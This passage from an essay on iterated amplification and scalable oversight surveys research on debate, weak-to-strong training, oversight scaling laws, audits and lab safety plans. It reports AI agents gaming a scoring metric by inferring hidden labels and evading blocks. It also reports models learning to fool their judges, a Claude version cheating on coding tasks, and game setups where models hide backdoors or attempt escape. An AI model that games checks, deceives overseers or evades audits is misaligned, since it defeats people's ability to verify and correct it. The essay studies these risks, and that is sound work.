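| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Chatbot, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| People with the chatbot, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the chatbot scored higher than the chatbot alone and higher than they did unaided. But the researchers left out one person per task who had done better alone than the chatbot, which left only four people in each task. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. Someone overseeing a superhuman model would not get this feedback. Even when the combined vote had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong on 19% of exam questions and 12% of story questions.

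*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these data and found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. They may have talked for longer about harder questions, but the pattern suggests a simple strategy of answering the questions you know and accepting the chatbot's answer to the rest.

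A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57% alone, they would have to know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the chatbot's answer to the rest, and it is right 57% of the time on those too, the team scores

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75, or 75%.

This matches the observed result even if nobody notices a mistake by the chatbot. The team wins because the person and the chatbot know different things. That advantage shrinks as models come to know nearly everything their overseers know.

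The strategy explains less of the result on the story questions, where the same calculation predicts 72% and people scored 77%. Participants often asked the chatbot for a quotation and searched the story for it, and checking the chatbot against the text seems to have helped.

### When deferring works just as well

Recchia and colleagues designed two studies on subjects that participants would know little about. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, which experts had verified. The chatbot answered exactly 75% of the questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

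In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They scored 55% alone, barely better than guessing, and 71% after questioning the chatbot. They would have done slightly better by accepting its first answer every time.

Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned analysis showed no reliable overall benefit. In a further analysis, reading both arguments did make people more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong, which is where an overseer most needs help. That test wasn't planned in advance, so it deserves less weight.

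The second study is closer to Christiano's idea of giving the judge more time than the model had. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer by GPT-4 and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to check, which GPT-4 had written. The freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. After their research, they became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. They may have found support for some of the claims in an answer and taken this as support for its conclusion.

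Poor help may partly explain the failure, since experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten other people who researched the questions without AI also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group is too small to show that AI help lowered the others' scores, but the result suggests that an overseer should form an opinion before reading the assistant's answer.

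Bowman and colleagues therefore tested whether a person and a chatbot could pool what they knew. Recchia and colleagues came closer to testing whether a person could tell when a more knowledgeable model was wrong, which an overseer in IDA has to do in every round.

### Hearing both sides

Seeing arguments for both answers is a simple form of *debate*, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested fuller debates in a study with 507 people. For each debate, the researchers wrote one true and one false statement about little-known developments in science and technology, for example in the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements before non-expert judges. About half of the judges started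 with a false belief about the general topic.

The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41% before a debate to 58% after it. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the true or the false statement as instructed, the share went from 51% to 49%. Because the debate group started unusually low, part of its gain could be a return towards the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers combined several people's judgements and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

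This is better evidence for human oversight than the earlier studies, because the judges had little useful knowledge and many had to change their minds. Still, a judge who is right 58% of the time is far from reliable enough to stop dangerous answers. The most confident judgements were 75% accurate, but they covered only about 28% of the cases.

Assistants would do much of the judging in later rounds of IDA, and Carro and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

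*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when AI judges do benefit from debate. A strong model solved a coding problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In one of the two conditions, a second copy of that model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, which the researchers could check automatically.

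| Strong model | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |

The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

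The critic helped even where the gap in ability was largest. To help, it had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check its objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs that failed. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing. These conditions are a promising hypothesis, since they are based on only five pairs.

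The critic in these experiments was as capable as the model it criticised. In IDA, the overseer's trusted helpers are copies of the *previous* assistant, which is weaker than the new one. The overseer could ask the new assistant to criticise its own answers, but would then depend on that assistant's honesty.

### A strong model with a weaker teacher

Even if the fourth premise fails and the overseer falls behind the assistant, training might still work, provided a strong model can learn what its teacher meant without copying the teacher's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that OpenAI ran in 2023 to test this. The researchers had a small model label examples, trained a much larger model on those labels, and compared the larger model's answers with the correct ones.

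They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 81%, then

PGR = (81 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.7.

A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. The student in the example recovers 70% of the gap but still gets 19% of the questions wrong.

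On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a far smaller model at the level of GPT-2. It had already learned a lot about the tasks from ordinary text, so the smaller model's labels only had to bring that knowledge out. Burns and colleagues then rewarded the student for trusting its own confident predictions when they conflicted with the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

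Students did worse at predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, which is the kind of judgement IDA needs most. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Developers use such predictions as rewards when they train chatbots on human preferences.

Burns and colleagues also tried a version of Christiano's bootstrapping, with each model teaching a slightly larger one. With two intermediate models, this clearly improved results on chess puzzles, helped only a little on language tasks, and didn't help at all with predicting preferences. The researchers suspect it helped with chess because chess was the only task where a larger gap between teacher and student had made learning harder. Small steps are therefore not always better, even when every model in the chain is trying to learn the right answer.

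A superhuman model might also copy its teachers' mistakes more readily than these students did. It would have been trained on a huge amount of human writing, so it could be very good at predicting what a person would say. If a person approves a flawed safety report, the model may find it easiest to learn to write what that person approves. GPT-4 had far less practice at predicting a small model's errors, so the experiments may make the problem look easier than it is.

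### AI agents improve the training method

In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents search for better ways to do weak-to-strong training. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes two levels of supervision. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 4 billion, and human researchers supervised nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that designed and ran the experiments.

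The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, the humans' result would correspond to a score of 64.6% and the agents' to 79.4%.

The agents did not see the correct labels, but they could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked and receive a PGR for each. They used this to infer the labels for the questions they were least sure about, changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. They also tried many random starting points and kept the ones that happened to score well. On coding tasks, where they had to predict whether a program was correct, they ran the program to find out.

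The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating. The team could do this because people still understood the agents' methods and could check them in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. Wen and colleagues expect later agents to produce ideas that are much harder to verify.

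The team then tried the agents' two best methods on other tasks, adjusting only their settings.

| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second-best method | 0.75 | Made results worse |

The results on mathematics are strong evidence that the best method was not specific to one set of questions. But when the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which could be chance. Anthropic also chose a problem that was unusually easy to automate, because progress could be measured with a single number. In IDA, an assistant might raise the ratings its overseer gives it just as quickly, but there would be no hidden answer key to show whether its behaviour had also improved.

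Debate may make such ratings harder to exploit. In an experiment reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved mathematics problems whose final answers the researchers could check, and the weaker Flash Lite judged and rewarded its solutions. When the solver trained alone, it quickly learned to fool the judge. Training a critic against the solver kept the judge accurate, and the solver recovered 45% of the gap. But without constraints on the solver and critic, the critic could learn to fool the judge instead.

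Of these experiments, this one is closest to a round of IDA that uses rewards, because the stronger model kept changing in response to its judge. The leading developers may not yet rely on anything similar, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using such oversight methods in production.

### Many small steps or one large one

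IDA needs oversight to succeed in round after round. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate the chance of this by treating each round as a game. The *Guard* oversees, and the *Houdini* tries to get past it. Both receive Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, and the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400)),

where G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Guard 400 points ahead wins 91% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

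A model's rating at overseeing can differ from its general ability, for which Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. If checking is easier than hiding, the Guard has a head start over a Houdini of the same general ability. In a chain of steps, each successfully overseen model becomes the Guard for a stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is

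P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

The best number of steps depends heavily on the head start. The next table applies the formula to made-up cases in which Guard and Houdini improve at the same rate as general ability grows.

| Guard's head start | Total gap in general ability | One step | Two steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 points | 400 points | 76% | 83% | 72% |
| 600 points | 1,600 points | 0.3% | 6% | 47% |
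| None | 400 points | 9% | 6% | 0.1% |

If the overseer starts with an advantage at oversight, dividing a large capability gap into small steps can make a hopeless task manageable, though too many steps create too many chances to fail. If the overseer lacks that advantage, each extra step only lowers the chance of success. IDA therefore needs both to keep each new assistant only slightly better than the last and to ensure that amplification gives the overseer a real advantage at spotting bad behaviour.

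Engels and colleagues rated language models on four games they played against each other. They then estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points stronger in general ability, using the number of oversight steps that makes success most likely.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group of six players | 13.5% |
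| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains hidden harmful behaviour | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would score 50% by tossing a coin, so its much better figure is not directly comparable with the others. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, general ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini, so the best number of steps rose with the gap. In Backdoor Code, it helped the Houdini more, and the best number of steps fell from two for a moderate gap to one for a large gap.

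One encouraging result in Debate was that judges improved with general ability, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard, so stronger judges may just have known more of the answers. In Backdoor Code, too, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their programs worked, not because they hid the harmful part better.

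These percentages don't estimate how often IDA would fail. The researchers instructed the Houdini to deceive or escape, whereas Christiano hopes to train assistants that never try. An AI narrator decided whether the fictional AI in Wargames had escaped, and planning an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. In Backdoor Code and Wargames, the Guard was a single model working alone, so those games didn't test how large a head start amplification could provide.

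The chain formula also assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the next. The true chance would be higher if an overseer that caught the first deception tended to catch the rest. It would be lower if a model that deceived one overseer then helped judge its successor, because the next step would begin with an untrustworthy Guard.

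## Is there a stage at which an assistant is both useful and safely limited?

Zhu's plan needs a stage at which the assistant can do useful work but can't do harm that its overseer would miss. Developers can make a first assistant harmless by making it weak enough, but that could also make it useless. For example, a model that could only repeat the question would never deceive anyone, but even a thousand copies of it could not help to train a better one.

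### Can a good imitator be weak?

Yudkowsky doubts that an assistant that learns by imitating people would ever be both useful and safely limited. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he argues that imitating a mind exactly takes more ability than outperforming it. A program that copied the style of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, well enough to fool a scholar would be harder to build than one that could beat him. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but needs pen and paper to imitate one. An AI that imitated people perfectly would need all of their abilities in addition to its own, and Yudkowsky doesn't see how it could be less than a superintelligence.

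If Yudkowsky is right, developers would need an extremely powerful AI that they had no reason to trust before they could begin the process meant to make powerful AI trustworthy. They would also need a reliable way to direct that AI at imitation, and he asks why they wouldn't use that method to align a powerful AI directly. A less dangerous AI could produce a cruder imitation, but the copy might not be intelligent, or developers might no longer know that it has good intentions. He expects that developers who try this will never get started because it takes too much computation, fail because they use weak AIs, or die because they use a superintelligence.

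Christiano's approach doesn't depend on perfect imitation. The assistant can make plenty of ordinary mistakes, as long as it never searches for ways to cause harm. Confusing two similar French words is incompetence, but an assistant that mistranslates a message to start a quarrel is pursuing an aim of its own. Amplification can make up for incompetence, for example by having other copies check the translation. Christiano hopes to arrange things so that "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment".

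This lowers the ability the first assistant needs, but somebody still has to tell the two kinds of mistake apart. Christiano relied on a smarter overseer to do this. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, he added that even if amplification failed, developers could use a system nearly as smart as the new AI to guide its training. He thought his critics tended to assume a huge gap between the new AI and the system guiding it.

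Language models have since settled part of this disagreement by showing that useful imitation doesn't require a superintelligence. They are first trained to predict human writing, and they became useful long before they could imitate a particular person faithfully. But Yudkowsky was asking for imitation good enough to reproduce a person's good intentions, and a model can write like a kind person without having learned whatever makes that person kind.

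A commenter on Zhu's FAQ worried that even if the useful stage exists, it will be short. The commenter thought the plan needed a first assistant good enough to stand in for a person, which would take technology close to that needed for *uploading*, or running a copy of a human mind on a computer. A trusted team of fast uploads could stop other AIs from arising and work out what to do next, without further rounds of IDA. The first assistants would help people develop uploading, so they would be needed only briefly, leaving even less time for later rounds.

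This objection is weaker against Zhu's own assistant, which answers questions and doesn't have to resemble anybody. The problem with that assistant is that the knowledge that makes it useful also lets it do a lot in very little time.

### The price of a limit

Reaching a safe stage also can't take too much time or labor while rivals keep working. Christiano once suggested training a million varied predictors, in the hope that at least one would predict people faithfully, and comparing them to identify the unfaithful ones. Yudkowsky estimated that this could take 14 million samples of human work, each a person thinking for a day, or about 56,000 working years in total. Christiano thought a clever method would need only a few samples for each bad predictor.

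The amount of computation was harder to dismiss, because running a million predictors takes a million times as much as running one. Christiano agreed that this was unacceptable, and he had already become pessimistic about the method. Yudkowsky would have accepted a slowdown of about 20 to 1, but Christiano wrote that "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed".

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every year. A developer whose safe method costs *c* times as much would then reach each level log₂ *c* years after a rival with the same budget. For a factor of ten, the delay would be about 3.3 years.

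| Cost compared with the rival's method | Delay if costs halve every year | Delay if costs halve every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 2 months | 1 month |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 20 times | 4.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 years | 10 years |

Another commenter on the FAQ understood Christiano to be aiming for systems at least 90% as efficient as unaligned ones, which corresponds to the first row. Faster progress shortens the delay in years, but the careful developer is still just as far behind the rival in ability.

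A permanent limit on reflection time could easily reduce an assistant's performance too much. Qwen3-32B, for example, lost much of its accuracy on contest problems when He and colleagues cut off its reasoning early. Zhu avoids most of this loss by restricting only the first assistant, which has to help train the second but doesn't have to compete with anything.

If the limit is temporary, the developer has to decide when to lift it. The developer will be most tempted to do so when a rival is close behind, whether or not the assistant is ready. A limit that makes the assistant only slightly less useful would be easier to keep. For example, developers could require copies of the assistant to communicate in readable text but let them think for as long as the task needs.

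### A question-answerer without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, proposed another kind of restricted question-answerer in February 2025. He and his colleagues call it *Scientist AI*. It may know a great deal and think for a long time, but it is meant to have no goals of its own. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

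Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data and estimates how likely each one is. A second part answers questions by combining the theories' predictions:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory).

Suppose an ordinary AI agent wants to change the settings of a power grid, and there are two theories of how the grid works. The first has a 90% chance of being right and puts the risk of a blackout at 0.1%. The second has a 10% chance and puts the risk at 30%. The combined risk is

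0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.031, or 3.1%.

If the operators refuse any action with a risk above 1%, Scientist AI would block the change, even though the more likely theory implies the change is safe. Bengio and his colleagues want to use Scientist AI both as this kind of guardrail around AI agents and for scientific research.

Extra computation should let Scientist AI consider more theories and estimate the probabilities better, so its usefulness and safety could improve together. In this respect it is more attractive than Zhu's limit, which, if it makes an assistant safer, does so by making it less useful.

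The main objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Somebody could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out the action, report the result and ask again. Companies have a strong incentive to do this because customers will pay for an AI that finishes a job. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail presupposes that agents will exist, and its estimates then have to be right about the specific plans that a capable agent has chosen.

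The design also depends on training a large network that actually computes these probabilities and doesn't acquire goals in the process. Developers would have to check this by examining the network's internals, as they would with any other model. I find the proposal more promising than a time limit as a description of a safe question-answerer, but much of the difficulty of building one remains.

### Starting from a capable model

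The leading developers have followed neither proposal. They start with a large, knowledgeable model and let it reason at length, then try to make it trustworthy and use it to help with the next model.

The approach to the safety of very capable AI that Google DeepMind set out in April 2025 includes *amplified oversight*, which uses AI to help people judge a model's work. Ideally, they would judge it as well as if they understood all of the model's reasons for producing it, which is close to Christiano's informed oversight. DeepMind also plans to monitor models and restrict their access, so that even a misaligned model would have trouble causing serious harm. The approach assumes that AI will improve without large, sudden jumps.

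Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a plan for what it calls early AGI, meaning models about as good as human experts in at least some important fields. Developers train a pretrained model to be helpful and honest, using human and AI feedback, and audit it several times along the way. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training to an earlier point and try again. Once a model passes, they release it gradually and keep monitoring it.

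Anthropic has already done this on a small scale. Audits of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found that the model was cheating on coding tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed the problem.

The essay acknowledges that repeated testing can make the tests less reliable. If developers keep retraining until a model passes, they may select one that evades the audits. As a rough illustration, suppose each audit misses a misaligned model 20% of the time, and the misses are independent. Six audits would all miss it only 0.0064% of the time, so after 1,000 misaligned attempts the chance that one had passed would be about 6%. With two audits, that chance would be 18% after only five attempts. Real audits probably share blind spots, which would make these figures too optimistic.

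Parts of the 2018 proposal are recognisable in these plans, but the restricted assistant is not.

| In the 2018 proposal | In the developers' plans |
|---|---|
| The first assistant is weak | The starting model is already capable |
| The assistant has little time to reflect | Models reason at length, mostly in text |
| The overseer's approval trains the assistant | People's and AI models' preferences do much of the training, alongside automatic rewards |
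| Earlier assistants help the overseer | AI helps people to judge and audit models |
| Each assistant's good behaviour supports the case for the next | Developers test each model again and retrain it if it fails |

*Putting up Bumpers* still assumes something like the limit on reflection. It gives several reasons why an early AGI would struggle to evade half a dozen audits, one being that it probably couldn't do much more reasoning within a forward pass than today's models can. Zhu wanted to limit how long the assistant thinks, whereas Anthropic hopes that architecture will limit how much it can think *unseen*. Developers get this limit without sacrificing anything as long as they keep using such architectures, but switching to latent reasoning would remove it.

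The audits also work only if the model is not far more capable than its auditors. Anthropic expects both of the plan's key assumptions to start failing once models are substantially superhuman. A model might then find ways around the audits that no human tester had thought of, and existing training methods might no longer be enough to align it. By then, Anthropic hopes to have trustworthy early AGI systems that can do much of the safety research. So the plan still needs a stage at which a model is both useful and containable, but the model at that stage is now a researcher as good as a human expert rather than a question-answerer with no time to think.

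### How long might the stage last?

Models may not stay at that level for long, because they are already helping to build their successors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a study by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have improved them about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

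The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even so, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

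It can also be hard to know when a model has left the safe stage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 were low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow this process down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic is starting with a voluntary 14-day wait and has delayed pretraining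 its own next model by at least six weeks.

In IDA's terms, the wait would come between distilling an assistant and using it in the next amplification. If a company normally took 120 days to go from one model to the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen each round by 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

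The value of the wait depends on what people can discover during it, and Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment suggests that they need to see more than the model's answers. Amodei's proposal therefore seems stronger because it includes evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. His essay gives less support for the idea that this will be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

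Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, not months. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He doesn't expect companies to close the gap through their "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI.

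### Carlsmith's three conditions

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to make those plans more definite. He focuses on what he calls an *alignment MVP* ("minimum viable product"), an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People could still supervise it, and might step in only when they found a problem.

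Carlsmith argues that a useful and safely limited assistant should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and is probably much easier. He also expects AIs capable of expert alignment research to exist before people lose control. An AI that could take over could probably do this research too, and would eventually have to, so that its successors would share its aims.

This is a good reason to expect a useful stage but a much weaker reason to expect a safe one, because an AI that can do the research may also be able to take over. Carlsmith's conditions are about getting the useful work out of such an AI safely.

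*People have to be able to evaluate the research.* Carlsmith is most hopeful about work that experiments or formal proofs can check. Some of this work resembles ordinary science, where people have a good record of telling sound results from unsound ones. For other questions, such as whether a whole approach to safety makes sense, people have to rely largely on reasoning, as in philosophy. AI can help people judge such work, but Carlsmith doubts it could help an average online worker assess new research in string theory. He hopes automating the easier research will produce better ways to evaluate the rest.

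There is good evidence that AI can do the easier research. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten common alignment failures, including deception and flattery, while preserving the models' abilities. Their best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The agents took six hours on average to overtake the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers. This comparison favours the agents somewhat, because each person had up to eight hours to develop one idea, while the agents could keep testing and improving theirs. The agents also worked only on failures that a benchmark can score, which excludes the misleading safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues warn about.

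*The AIs must not be scheming, or people must be able to get good research from them anyway.* A scheming AI, one that secretly works towards power for itself, might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. It might do this only in alignment research, so good work in other sciences would be less reassuring. Developers might find that scheming doesn't arise, or learn to detect and prevent it. Carlsmith considers the remaining option, using scheming AIs, "quite scary" because it would require very reliable ways to check their work.

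*Developers have to commit enough resources.* Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on. Automating it would take time, money, computing power and a lot of tedious practical effort. Carlsmith has no clever answer and thinks developers have to make the time and do the work.

Zhu's FAQ mostly discusses the first two conditions and says little about the third, even though a developer could have a suitable assistant and still use it almost entirely for something else.

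### Would companies use their models this way?

Critics expect companies to use AI researchers mostly for capabilities work. AI companies already employ many people who could do alignment research, but most of their researchers work on capabilities. If a company divided AI labor the same way, its alignment research would grow but not catch up. Suppose 5% of its research effort goes to alignment, and AI makes all of its research ten times as productive. The company would do ten times as much alignment research as before, but it would still do 19 times as much research on everything else as on alignment.

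Devoting a constant share of a company's effort to alignment might be enough, depending on how hard alignment is. Alignment work might keep pace with capabilities research if the same AI speeds up both, and it could even gain more if capabilities research depends more heavily on scarce computing power. A company might also change its priorities once its models were clearly close to being dangerous.

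But a rival will probably be only a few months behind at that point. A company that now says it must focus on capabilities to stay competitive could say the same then, with more at stake. *Putting up Bumpers* acknowledges that making a model demonstrably safe could be slow and expensive, and that the plan works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time. A legally required wait would help by holding rivals to the same delay, but it would not oblige companies to spend the time on alignment.
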